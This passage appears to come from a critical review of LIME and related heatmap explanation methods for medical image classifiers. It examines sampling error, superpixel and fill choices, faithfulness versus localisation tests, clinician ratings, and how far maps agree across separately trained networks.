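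Both teams also kept the superpixels fixed between runs. Quickshift has its own random seed, which Tan and colleagues held constant to isolate the effect of sampling. A user who reruns the software without fixing that seed may get slightly different superpixel borders as well.

### When the network's output hardly changes

Even with sensible weights, LIME needs the network's output to vary from copy to copy. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024), in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, showed that it can vary too little. Their network gave a photograph of a hyena a probability of 99.46%. They divided the photograph into 50, 100, 150 and 200 superpixels and ran default LIME with 1,000 copies. The outputs varied enough for some regions to stand out with 50 superpixels, but with more, the outputs bunched together and the coefficients became small and nearly equal.

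This happens because the share of hidden superpixels varies less when there are more of them. With 50 superpixels, about 95% of copies have between 36% and 64% hidden, but with 200 the range is only about 43% to 57%. If the network no longer recognises the hyena when half the picture is missing, almost every copy gets an output near zero. In a photograph of an indigo bunting, most outputs stayed high with the mean-colour fill because the network still recognised the bird, while black fill gave a much better spread. When most outputs are near zero or most are high, the true differences between superpixels are small, so chance error has more influence on which ones rank highest.

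Rashid and colleagues proposed stratified sampling. For each copy, their version first draws a number q between 0 and 1, then leaves each superpixel on with probability q. Nearly complete scans become as common as half-hidden ones. To keep the fit unbiased, they multiply the weight of a copy with m of d superpixels on by

(d + 1) · C(d, m) / 2^d,

where C(d, m) is the number of ways to choose m superpixels out of d. On 150 photographs the outputs covered a wider range, the coefficients differed more from one another, and R² was higher on average.

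These results are less conclusive than they look, because chance error also spreads the coefficients apart and inflates an R² calculated on the copies used for the fit. The correction increases that error by giving most of the weight back to the half-hidden copies, which reduces the effective sample size. With 200 superpixels, the usual formula makes 1,000 corrected copies equivalent to only about 125 ordinary ones. The highlighted spot on the hyena stayed in about the same place when the superpixels changed, which is better evidence, but each of those maps was an average of ten runs.

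### How superpixels limit what LIME can highlight

LIME gives each superpixel a single coefficient, so it cannot highlight anything smaller. Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues compared three superpixel algorithms, quickshift, SLIC and Felzenszwalb's method, on lymph node slides. They adjusted the settings until all three produced the same number of superpixels for an image, so that only the borders differed. In most cases the three maps roughly agreed on the important areas, and the darkest regions overlapped at least partly. SLIC tended to give the lowest coefficients.

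The maps differed most when uniform-looking tumour filled the whole image. Most maps of these images were almost blank, even though the network was confident. Felzenszwalb's method sometimes merged the tissue into one giant superpixel, which often got a coefficient above 0.95. A reader could therefore see an empty map or a solid block of colour for the same prediction, depending on the segmentation algorithm.

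A simple calculation shows why the maps were blank. Suppose that a network outputs 1 if at least one of p tumour superpixels is visible, and 0 otherwise. When a given tumour superpixel is on, the output is always 1. When it is off, the output is still 1 unless the other p − 1 are off too, which has a probability of 1/2^(p−1). With equal weights, its coefficient is therefore

1 / 2^(p−1).

With 20 tumour superpixels, this is about 0.000002. The tumour fully determines the output, but no single piece of it is needed. The same problem could also affect diseases that spread across both lungs.

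Medical images are hard to divide well because many lesions have soft edges and many scans are noisy. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that LIME favours sharp borders between superpixels and that noise can greatly change their sizes, and therefore the areas LIME marks. *LIMEcraft* lets users draw superpixels by hand, so a radiologist could make a nodule its own region, but the map can only show the influence of regions that somebody thought to draw.

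The most detailed measurements of repeatability come from scanned documents. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) trains a ResNet-50 to sort pages into types such as invoices and forms, then runs LIME repeatedly with different ways of dividing the page and calculates the average rank correlation between runs.

| Regions | Rank correlation between runs |
|---|---|
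| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 |
| Boxes around text | 0.933 |
| Grid of 4 × 4 | 0.975 |
| Text boxes plus a 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 |
| Text boxes plus a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 |

Repeatability fell as the number of regions rose. More regions mean more coefficients to estimate from the same copies, and each region usually has less influence. The exact values may not apply to default LIME, because Telnoff and colleagues used black fill, straight-line distance with a width of 1, and no ridge penalty. They also ranked every region on the page, including those that hardly matter, so their test was stricter than the one by Lindl and colleagues.

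Large regions can also make LIME miss small features, a drawback the table does not show. Many of the documents carry identification codes that reveal their type. In 15 of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region. With SLIC, the code was in the top five in only five of those 15, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39. Telnoff and colleagues attribute this to SLIC merging the small code with the blank paper around it. They chose the 15 documents because the text boxes had found the code there, so the comparison favours text boxes. But a hospital marker in the corner of an X-ray is also small and surrounded by empty background, so LIME could miss it in the same way on every run.

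Other studies also suggest that superpixels matter a great deal. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, compared four superpixel algorithms on biological images and found that the highlighted areas varied strongly. Quickshift, LIME's default, matched the areas marked by people least well. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, varied the components of RISE, another method that hides random parts of an image. How they divided the image had a significant effect on their quality score, while the formula for calculating importance had little.

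### Settings in medical studies

Medical studies differ widely in these settings. *Explanation-Driven Deep Learning Model for Prediction of Brain Tumour Status* (Gaur, Bhandari and colleagues, 2022) used only 150 copies. *Explainable ensemble transfer learning for skin lesion classification with multi-method explainability validation* (Sravani and Koppu, 2026) used 2,000 copies and SLIC.

| Study | Images | Superpixels | Copies | Copies per superpixel |
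|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaur and colleagues | brain MRI | 22 and 24 in two examples | 150 | 6 to 7 |
| Sravani and Koppu | skin lesions | 50 | 2,000 | 40 |
| Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues | lymph node slides | usually 20 to 40 | 10,000 | 250 to 500 |

Chance error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies. All else being equal, 150 copies give about 2.6 times as much error as 1,000, and about eight times as much as 10,000. With 24 superpixels and 150 copies, the R² of LIME's fit would be about 0.16 even if the network's outputs were pure noise. Chance error may not matter if one superpixel dominates, but a reader with only one map cannot tell whether that superpixel dominates by chance.

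Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues ran LIME repeatedly with 10,000 copies and found that the coefficients typically differed by 0.0001 to 0.001 between runs, while the most important ones were usually between 0.5 and 0.9. The results were very repeatable, but only for one set of superpixels and one fill.

Sravani and Koppu also highlighted up to 20 of 50 superpixels, instead of the default five, provided that each had a coefficient of at least 0.01. If the superpixels are similar in size, the highlighted ones can cover two fifths of the image, and the weakest of them may change the probability by only one percentage point on average.

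### What replaces the hidden parts

The default fill barely changes an evenly grey lesion, so the network receives almost the same scan whether the superpixel is on or off. The superpixel's coefficient is therefore near zero even if the network's diagnosis depends on the lesion. Garreau and Mardaoui noted this risk from their formula for the coefficients in the limit of many perturbed copies, so adding more copies cannot fix it.

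Black fill removes the grey patch, but on a CT scan black usually means air, so a black superpixel in solid tissue can resemble an air pocket. On a stained tissue slide, large black patches rarely occur. The network was not trained on scans with half their superpixels blacked out, so a drop in the output may mean that it relied on the hidden tissue or that it reacted to the black shapes. Architectures also differ in how they react. Innani and colleagues warn that unrealistic changes to tissue limit what researchers can learn about biology from LIME's maps.

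Tan and colleagues compared the default fill with black, white, red, blue and yellow. The average Jaccard index between the resulting maps stayed below 0.7 with more than 2,000 copies, even for the single top superpixel. It is hard to know how much of this disagreement the fill caused, because changing the seed could also change the map considerably at their settings.

A more realistic option is inpainting, in which a second network fills the gaps with plausible content. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) introduced this as LIME-G in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*. Lindl and colleagues followed with LILI, which uses a newer inpainting network called LaMa. They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features that an image network extracts from real and altered images. Lower values mean the two sets of images are more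 alike.

| Method | Fréchet inception distance | Kendall's W over ten runs | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, mean colour | 30.5 | 0.889 | 4.4 |
| LIME-G | 56.5 | 0.723 | about 9 |
| LILI | 6.7 | 0.852 | about 12 |

LIME-G's copies were less realistic by this measure than copies patched with the mean colour, so inpainting is not always an improvement. Even a good inpainting network can restore what LIME is meant to hide. In one picture of three rose hips, quickshift left slivers of the fruit outside the hidden area, and LaMa reconstructed the rose hips from them. Lindl and colleagues solved this by enlarging each hidden area by a few pixels, which makes neighbouring superpixels overlap.

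Inpainting also made the maps less repeatable. A mean-colour fill makes a superpixel look the same every time it is hidden, but an inpainting network works from whatever is still visible, so the result depends on which other superpixels are hidden. Lindl and colleagues suggest this and the overlap as the likely reasons.

LaMa was trained on pictures of places and celebrities' faces, so a hospital would probably need an inpainting network trained on scans. Such a network might replace a tumour with healthy tissue, or with another tumour if its training scans contained many tumours. The heatmap would then partly reflect what the inpainting network had learned.

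### Making the maps more stable

The simplest way to get the same map twice is to fix the random seed, but this leaves the chance error in the map. Averaging several runs reduces that error. With the same superpixels and fill, the average of ten runs of 1,000 copies has roughly the same chance error as one run of 10,000, about a third of the error from one run of 1,000. The separate runs also show how much each coefficient varies, which a single large run does not. At the speed Lindl and colleagues measured, ten runs would take about 44 seconds.

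Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, surveyed the many variants of LIME and found that their number had itself become confusing. GLIME, the framework by Tan and colleagues, includes a version that builds the weights into the sampling. Instead of flipping fair coins and then discarding most of the copies through tiny weights, it leaves each superpixel on with probability

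1 / (1 + e^(−1/σ²)),

where σ is the width. Every copy then counts equally. Tan and colleagues proved that this version has the same limit as LIME with their weights but needs far fewer copies to approach it. At a width of 0.25, its Jaccard index was 0.952 with 128 copies and 0.998 with 1,024.

These scores are less impressive than they seem. By the formula, the probability of hiding a superpixel at that width is about one in nine million, so with 60 superpixels, a run of 1,000 copies would almost always consist of 1,000 unaltered images. The resulting map could repeat perfectly yet contain no information about the network. The software probably hid somewhat more than this, since the scores were slightly below 1. But at widths where the copies really differed, the repeatability index was lower (0.772 at a width of 0.5 and 0.661 at a width of 5, both with 1,024 copies).

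Another version of GLIME adds random noise to the image instead of hiding regions, so it needs no fill. Its index was between about 0.87 and 0.91 at every width tested. However, it measures how the output responds to changes in pixel values around the original image, not how it responds when a region disappears. Ten people also rated how well GLIME's and LIME's maps matched their own intuition about correct predictions, which does not show how well the maps match the network. GLIME averaged 3.37 out of 5, and LIME averaged 2.96.

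Deterministic LIME (DLIME) avoids random copies. It groups the training cases into clusters, finds the cluster closest to the case being explained and fits the linear model to the real cases in that cluster. *ITL-LIME* (2025) tested DLIME on tabular data and found a Jaccard index of 100%, but DLIME's surrogate was less faithful than the one from the paper's own method. DLIME is difficult to apply to scans because the same pixel in two chest scans may show different tissue, whereas two patients' blood pressure readings are directly comparable.

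BayLIME uses Bayesian regression, which combines the network's outputs with prior assumptions about the coefficients. When there are few copies, the assumptions have more influence and the result varies less, but a wrong assumption would make the map wrong in the same way on every run. In one of *ITL-LIME*'s comparisons, BayLIME scored 0.97 and S-LIME, which uses a statistical test to decide how many copies are enough, scored 0.95.

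None of these repeatability scores shows that a map is correct. Most of the methods reduce random error for a given set of superpixels and fill, but not errors caused by the choice of superpixels or fill. For example, averaging a hundred runs with the default fill would still give the evenly grey lesion a coefficient near zero.

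## Does the heatmap follow the network, and does it find the disease?

A heatmap is faithful if the regions it scores highly are the ones that change the network's output, and it localises well if those regions overlap the area that experts marked as diseased. A heatmap can localise well without being faithful, so a coloured patch on a tumour does not prove that the network has found the tumour. The table shows how this can happen in a scan with a lung nodule and a hospital marker in the corner.

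| | Map highlights the nodule | Map highlights something else |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful map | The network relies on the nodule. | The network relies on the marker, and the map highlights the marker. |
| Unfaithful map | The network relies on the marker, but the map highlights the nodule. | The network relies on the nodule, but the map highlights a rib. |

A radiologist who can see the nodule can tell which column a case belongs in, but not which row. In the bottom left case, the map doesn't show that the network relies on the marker, so anyone who checks the map against the nodule will be falsely reassured.

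An overlap score therefore depends on both the network and the map. A low score can mean that the network used the wrong cue, or that it used the right cue but the map is inaccurate. To measure faithfulness separately, researchers have to experiment on the network.

### Removing the most important regions first

The two standard experiments are the deletion and insertion tests. Deletion starts with the full image and removes regions or single pixels in order of their score, highest first. If the map is faithful, the network's probability should fall quickly. Insertion starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the regions in the same order, so the probability should rise quickly. With d regions and an output yₖ after k steps, the score on either test is the area under the curve,

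(1/d) · Σ (yₖ₋₁ + yₖ) / 2, with the sum running from k = 1 to d.

Low scores are good for deletion and high scores are good for insertion.

In the earlier example with three superpixels, the network's output was 0.05 + 0.50A + 0.10C + 0.30AC, where A was a nodule and C a strip of image border. The third superpixel, a rib, had no effect. LIME ranked the nodule first, the border second and the rib last.

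| Order | Output as regions disappear | Deletion score | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule, border, rib (LIME) | 0.95, 0.15, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Border, nodule, rib | 0.95, 0.55, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Rib, border, nodule | 0.95, 0.95, 0.55, 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

LIME's order does best on both tests. But the scores depend only on the order, so a good score isn't evidence that the sizes of the coefficients are right. A map that gave the nodule 0.46 and the border 0.44 would get the same scores as LIME's map, which gave them 0.65 and 0.25.

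A more serious weakness is that both tests use the same kind of altered images as LIME. If the network reacts to the fill itself, LIME with black fill will give high coefficients to the superpixels that lower the probability most when blacked out. A deletion test with black fill will remove those superpixels first, the probability will drop, and the map will score well even if the tissue underneath has nothing to do with the diagnosis. If LIME instead uses the mean colour and the test uses black, the map may score badly even though it correctly describes how the network responds to mean-colour patches.

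Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, discuss a test called Remove and Retrain, which retrains the network without the features that the explanation ranked highest. Retraining means the altered images are no longer unfamiliar to the network. But Krishna and colleagues point out that people often use explanations without access to the model, and retraining also produces a different network from the one the map was meant to explain. For LIME, a low R² is a warning sign that takes less computation, and it means the surrogate imitates the network poorly.

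### What the tests show on medical images

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 methods on everyday photographs and on ten sets of small medical images, including CT slices, retinal scans, tissue slides and ultrasound. LIME was not among them. The most similar method tested was occlusion, the only one that, like LIME, needs nothing but the network's outputs.

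The benchmark covered a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and CLIP, a transformer trained to match pictures with captions. No method ranked first on all three. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had the best overall rank on ResNet-50 but came near the bottom on the vision transformer, where Grad-CAM was best. Occlusion came third on ResNet-50, fifth on the vision transformer and first on CLIP. Rankings also varied with the kind of image. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM did well on photographs (an average rank of 2.67) and badly on CT (7.78). LIME's results on one network and one kind of image are therefore unlikely to hold for all others, although this benchmark doesn't give LIME's actual rank.

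The overall ranks also mix different properties, because they average six measures. One is how little the map changes when the image has slight noise added. Kowsar and colleagues describe two others as measures of localisation, but neither uses expert annotations. Both restore parts of a blurred image and record the network's output, so they are closer to the insertion test. In the ResNet-50 results, these two measures have identical values for every method and dataset, so the average counts the same numbers twice.

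The supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* contains a good illustration of how the deletion and insertion tests can fail. The benchmark included a variant of integrated gradients that follows random paths, as a lower bound that any serious method should beat. All of these scores are for ResNet-50:

| Images | Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
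|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Grad-CAM | 0.630 | 0.165 |
| Photographs | Random paths | 0.149 | 0.082 |
| Breast ultrasound | Occlusion | 0.864 | 0.913 |
| Breast ultrasound | Random paths | 0.868 | 0.919 |

On photographs, Grad-CAM scored clearly better than the random paths on the insertion test, but the random paths scored better on the deletion test. On breast ultrasound, neither test separated occlusion from the random paths. The network's confidence stayed high as the supposedly important pixels disappeared, so the order of removal hardly mattered.

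### Better localisation without better faithfulness

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, measured whether the same heatmaps followed the network and whether they found the tumour. They trained ResNet-50 networks to sort 3,064 brain MRI slices from 233 patients into three types of tumour. For half of the networks, they added a training objective that rewards Grad-CAM maps that flip or shift with the image when it is flipped or cropped. They did not use radiologists' tumour outlines in training. The study used only Grad-CAM, not LIME.

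| | Ordinary training | Consistency objective |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring pixel lies in the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the map's total score in the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both measures of localisation improved. Of the three faithfulness measures, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The changes of 0.05 are no larger than the variation between the five test groups, and the researchers used only one random seed, so we can't conclude that faithfulness changed. The results do show that localisation can clearly improve without a clear gain in faithfulness. The maps may have shifted towards the tumours because the new networks relied more on the tumours, which would improve localisation even if Grad-CAM was no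 more faithful than before.

The results for pituitary tumours are more extreme. The ordinary networks classified about 95% of these slices correctly, yet the highest-scoring pixel lay inside the tumour in only 7% of cases. Grad-CAM may have failed, or it may have correctly shown that the networks relied on something other than the tumour. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a network can predict the tumour type in this dataset without the tumour, for example from the anatomy in the slice chosen to represent it.

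### Eight heatmap methods on chest X-rays

Arun and colleagues did not include LIME among the eight methods they tested in 2020. All eight use gradients or a CNN's internal activations: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, a smoothed version of integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM and XRAI. XRAI adds up integrated gradients over whole regions, so its maps look somewhat like LIME's.

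The first of their four tests measured localisation. They used 1,068 test X-rays for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), 246 of them positive, and 1,486 for pneumonia, 601 of them positive. Experts had outlined each pneumothorax and drawn boxes around the pneumonia. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if a map covers the whole diseased area and little else.

They also scored two alternatives to heatmaps. One was an "average mask", the average of all the expert outlines or boxes from the training and validation images. It is the same for every patient, so it contains no information about the individual X-ray or the network. The other was a network trained on the expert annotations to find the disease, a U-Net for pneumothorax and a RetinaNet for pneumonia.

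| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Trained localiser | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI (best heatmap method) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients (worst) | 0.024 | 0.160 |

Only XRAI beat the average mask. Of the other seven methods, three were statistically indistinguishable from the average mask for pneumothorax and four were worse. For pneumonia, all seven scored lower than the mask. Because a disease tends to appear in certain parts of the chest, a map can overlap it fairly well without using the image.

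The trained localisers did better than every heatmap method, unsurprisingly, since they learned from the outlines and boxes while the classifiers saw only labels. This doesn't show that the heatmaps misreported the classifiers, but it supports the advice of Arun and colleagues that people who want to find the disease should train a network for that purpose.

The second test checked faithfulness without hiding anything. The researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, until none of its training remained. A faithful map should change greatly as a result. They compared the old and new maps using the structural similarity index, which combines brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. To pass, a method had to produce old and new maps that were less alike than maps of two different X-rays usually were. Five of the eight methods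 failed on pneumothorax, and two failed on pneumonia.

XRAI failed on both datasets, although it localised best on both. Its maps depended heavily on the structure of the X-ray and comparatively little on what the network had learned. Maps from SmoothGrad and its relative, smoothed integrated gradients, overlapped the pneumonia boxes better when the network had random weights than when it was fully trained.

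The third test compared maps from two InceptionV3 networks trained from different random starting states. The fourth compared maps from an InceptionV3 and a DenseNet121. The table gives the structural similarity for the best and worst methods.

| | Same architecture, retrained | Different architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, highest | 0.643 (XRAI) | 0.487 (XRAI) |
| Pneumothorax, lowest | 0.176 (SmoothGrad) | 0.169 (plain gradients) |
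| Pneumonia, highest | 0.836 (XRAI) | 0.754 (XRAI) |
| Pneumonia, lowest | 0.270 (SmoothGrad) | 0.184 (SmoothGrad) |

Two separately trained U-Nets reached 0.976, and two RetinaNets reached 0.802. XRAI's high scores are less impressive than they look, because a method that barely responds to a network's weights will produce similar maps for different networks. Low scores are also ambiguous, because the networks themselves may rely on different regions.

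### How well LIME's maps overlap the disease

*SHAMSUL* (Alam, Hollmén and colleagues, 2023) measured how well LIME localises findings on chest X-rays. The network, a DenseNet-121, was trained on 223,414 images to recognise 14 findings and tested on another 234 images. Two radiologists had outlined ten of the findings. LIME made each heatmap from 1,000 altered copies of the image, and an automatic threshold turned the map into a highlighted area.

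The main score was the intersection over union (Jaccard index) of the map and the outline. LIME's best average was 0.225, for fluid in the lung tissue (oedema). If the two areas were the same size, about 37% of each would overlap the other. LIME's worst average was zero, for lung lesions, but the test set contained only one image with a lesion. Other methods were not much better. The best average for any finding was 0.234 with Grad-CAM and 0.301 with SHAP.

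The hit rate is a more lenient score that counts a map as a hit if its most representative point lies inside the outline. The next table shows the hit rate alongside the network's skill, measured as the probability that the network ranks a random image with the finding above a random image without it. A skill of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Finding | Images with the finding | Network's skill | LIME's hit rate |
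|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 67 | 0.91 | 0.015 |
| Support devices | 107 | 0.89 | 0.271 |
| Lung opacity | 126 | 0.87 | 0.089 |
| Oedema | 45 | 0.87 | 0.156 |
| Enlarged heart | 68 | 0.80 | 0.311 |
| Pneumothorax | 8 | 0.68 | 0.245 |
| Widened mediastinum | 109 | 0.60 | 0.092 |
| Atelectasis | 80 | 0.53 | 0.025 |
| Lung lesion | 1 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Consolidation | 33 | 0.51 | 0.031 |

We can learn little about LIME from the low hit rates at the bottom of the table, because we would not expect a network that cannot recognise atelectasis to rely on it. By contrast, the network recognised pleural effusion very well, but LIME's point almost never fell on the fluid, and the points from SHAP and Grad-CAM never did. Either the network used some other sign, or all three methods failed.

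Alam and colleagues don't separate these possibilities. On one X-ray with a lung opacity, LIME highlighted the left shoulder and an artefact on top of it, which they count as a mistake by LIME. But if the network had used the artefact, the heatmap would be a correct explanation. They also judged by eye that LIME's maps were the most medically meaningful of the four methods, but acknowledge that no clinicians assessed the maps. They didn't compare the maps with an average mask, which matters most for a finding like an enlarged heart, because the heart is in roughly the same place on every X-ray.

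LIME did worse on brain MRI. In *MRxaI*, Blake, Chockler and colleagues (2023) explained the outputs of a ResNet-50 that detected brain tumours called low-grade gliomas in scans from 110 patients. Of the 1,370 slices with a tumour, they excluded 118 in which the network had missed it. The Dice coefficient, a common overlap score, is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. They found it inadequate on its own because it ignores how far the highlighted area is from the tumour, so their main measure was a "penalised" version that averages the Dice coefficient with scores for distance and similarity in size. They reported both measures.

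| Method | Penalised Dice (main measure) | Plain Dice |
|---|---|---|
| ReX | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| SHAP | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| RISE | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.28 | 0.16 |

Chockler helped develop ReX. Blake and colleagues blame LIME's low scores on its superpixels, which were mostly larger than the relevant anatomy, and on the mean-colour fill, which changes little in a fairly uniform brain scan.

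The way they turned the maps into areas probably lowered LIME's score as well. They kept LIME's default display, which marks up to five superpixels, but for SHAP, RISE and Grad-CAM they added the highest-ranked pixels first and stopped once the network again detected a tumour. Their images had about 40 superpixels. Suppose that all 40 were the same size and the tumour filled one. Even if LIME ranked that superpixel first, marking four others as well would limit the plain Dice coefficient to 0.33. The network also treated eyeballs as signs of cancer, and on slices where it did so, a faithful map would have to highlight the eyes and would score lower as a result.

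### What dermatologists and radiologists thought of the maps

In two other studies, doctors judged LIME's maps. In *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* (Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues, 2023), two dermatologists graded 100 images that a network had correctly classified as melanoma. They graded each lesion's asymmetry and border from 0 to 2, then did the same for each heatmap without knowing which method had produced it. Equal grades counted as total agreement and a difference of one as partial agreement. For colour, they judged directly how well the map matched the most abnormal areas.

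LIME reached total agreement in 35.6% of all gradings and at least partial agreement in 89.8%, second only to Grad-CAM with 40.0% and 93.6%. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because two people picking grades from 0 to 2 at random would agree totally in 33% of cases and at least partially in 78%. On borders, LIME reached 35% and 83%.

LIME did best on asymmetry, with 57.5% total agreement. But Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues suspect this is a coincidence, because LIME divides a lesion into irregular patches, which nearly always make the map asymmetric, and melanomas are usually asymmetric too. Total agreement on colour, which they consider probably the most relevant criterion, was only 14.5%, the lowest of the five methods. One dermatologist ranked LIME fourth by preference and the other ranked it last. One found its patches hard to interpret, and the other complained that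 similar-looking areas of skin got different colours.

The mammogram study is much smaller. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification*, Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan asked two radiologists to score maps of five benign and five malignant images from 0 (completely different from their own opinion) to 3 (complete agreement). Each radiologist could therefore give a method at most 30 points.

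| Method | First radiologist | Second radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4 | 4 |
| RISE | 11 | 4 |
| SHAP | 6 | 7 |

No map got a 3. On the malignant images, the first radiologist gave LIME one point out of 15 and the second gave it none. Rafferty and colleagues conclude that RISE was the best method, but this depends on the first radiologist's scores, since the second gave RISE no more points than LIME. With ten images, the ranking means little, but the low scores for all three methods are harder to dismiss.

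The network had classified 96% of 56 test images correctly, so the researchers assumed that the explanation methods were at fault rather than the network. High accuracy is weak evidence for that, as the pituitary tumours showed. All three methods also tended to highlight the background on the same mammograms, usually those with an irregular breast shape, as one would expect if the network relied on the background in those images.

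### Why two methods can disagree about the same network

Rafferty and colleagues also compared LIME, RISE and SHAP with one another on those 56 mammograms. They took the pixels in LIME's top six superpixels and the same number of top pixels from RISE and from SHAP. On average, LIME shared 28% of its pixels with RISE and 25% with SHAP, and only 9% were common to all three.

Krishna and colleagues found much closer agreement between LIME and KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that hides superpixels at random and fits a linear model, much as LIME does. On photographs, with a ResNet-18, the two methods shared 95% of their top regions, and the rank correlation across regions was 0.90. They probably agreed mainly because both used the same regions, taken from existing outlines of the objects in each picture, and enough altered copies to give stable results. In the mammogram study, LIME and SHAP divided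 the image differently, so they could hardly have selected the same pixels. Methods that work on single pixels can disagree almost completely. Krishna and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad.

Even with identical regions and no chance error, methods can disagree because they measure different things. Suppose a network adds 0.70 to the probability of cancer if the image shows a whole lesion, which covers four superpixels, and 0.30 if it shows a hospital marker, which fits into one. Occlusion hides one region at a time, and because hiding any part of the lesion removes the full 0.70, it gives each part a score of 0.70. SHAP splits the 0.70 equally among the four parts. LIME, if it weights all copies of the image equally, averages each part's effect over copies in which the other parts are often missing too.

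| Method | Each part of the lesion | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, one superpixel at a time | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| SHAP | 0.175 | 0.30 |
| LIME with equal weights | 0.09 | 0.30 |

Occlusion ranks the lesion first, while SHAP and LIME rank the marker first. All of these numbers are correct, so a disagreement like this doesn't show that a method is broken or that the network is unreliable.

Sometimes, though, one of the maps is wrong. In the brain MRI study, RISE often highlighted the front of the head. Blake and colleagues traced this to the random masks, which almost never covered that area. It was visible in nearly every altered image that the network still classified as a tumour, so RISE scored it as important. Maps that agree can also be wrong because of how the images were altered. If LIME and KernelSHAP use the same superpixels and mean-colour fill, both will miss an evenly grey lesion.

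Practitioners seem to have no settled way of resolving disagreements between explanation methods. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods for the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. In 86% of the answers about resolving a disagreement in a separate survey, respondents either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. It would make more sense to start from the question being asked. Someone who wants to know whether the network would give the same diagnosis without the marker can test this directly, without a heatmap, by covering the marker on the original scan and running the network again.

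## How far networks that give the same diagnosis share a heatmap

A heatmap describes one network, so reading it as information about the disease assumes that another network of similar accuracy would produce much the same map. If LIME highlights the same patch for ten separately trained networks, the patch probably has something to do with the label. But a radiologist can learn little about the patient from a single map if the highlighted patch is different for each network.

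Two maps can also differ because of random error in LIME or randomness in training, even if both networks have the same architecture. To find out how much the architecture matters, researchers need to rerun LIME on the same network and retrain the same architecture. Poudel and Veksler report neither check for their lung CT networks, but they address the question directly, and their results show why these controls matter.

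### Three networks and one set of lung slices

Poudel and Veksler trained their small CNN, their vision transformer and the new layers of their frozen ResNet50 on the same slices. They enlarged the training set to 2,176 images by rotating, flipping and zooming the originals, and used the same optimiser and loss function for each network. They then ran LIME on the test images, using 1,000 altered copies to make each map. The networks shared one set of superpixels for each image, so differences in superpixel borders cannot explain differences between the maps.

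ResNet50 classified 98.61% of the test images correctly, the CNN 97.91% and the transformer 93.75%. Each network ranked a random cancer slice above a random slice without cancer about 99% of the time. Poudel and Veksler calculated two Pearson correlations for each pair of networks, one between their probabilities and one between their LIME maps. A Pearson correlation is 1 if two sets of numbers rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

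| Pair | Predictions | LIME maps |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and ResNet50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| CNN and transformer | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| ResNet50 and transformer | 0.99 | 0.24 |

They conclude that the networks reached nearly identical predictions through "fundamentally different visual reasoning processes". They also write that the networks shared less than 0.26 of their "explanatory signal", but this mistakes a correlation for a proportion. At a correlation of 0.25, one map accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. But they overstate the difference when they write that the networks attended to "completely different parts of the image", because all three correlations are positive.

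A correlation of 0.25 is hard to picture on a scan because it is unclear from the description whether they correlated all the coefficients or only the areas that LIME marked. If they used only the marked areas, and each map marked five of 60 equally large superpixels, 0.25 would mean that two maps shared between one and two of their five superpixels on average. Two random selections would share 0.4 on average. If they correlated the maps pixel by pixel, large superpixels counted for more than small ones, so a big piece of background could affect the result more than a nodule.

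### How many scans and how many patients

Poudel and Veksler say they put 10% of 1,190 images into the test set, which would be 119. But no whole number of correct answers out of 119 gives the transformer's accuracy of 93.75%. The smallest test set that fits all three accuracies has 144 images. If that was the size, the CNN made three mistakes, ResNet50 made two and the transformer made nine. The CNN and ResNet50 differ by a single image, which is too small a difference to show which is better. The transformer may really have been worse.

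The small number of patients is a bigger problem. Alyasriy (2023), in *The IQ-OTH/NCCD lung cancer dataset*, describes the images as slices from only 110 cases (40 malignant, 15 benign and 55 normal), or about 11 slices per case. Poudel and Veksler call the 1,190 images "CT scans" and do not mention keeping each patient's slices together when they split the data.

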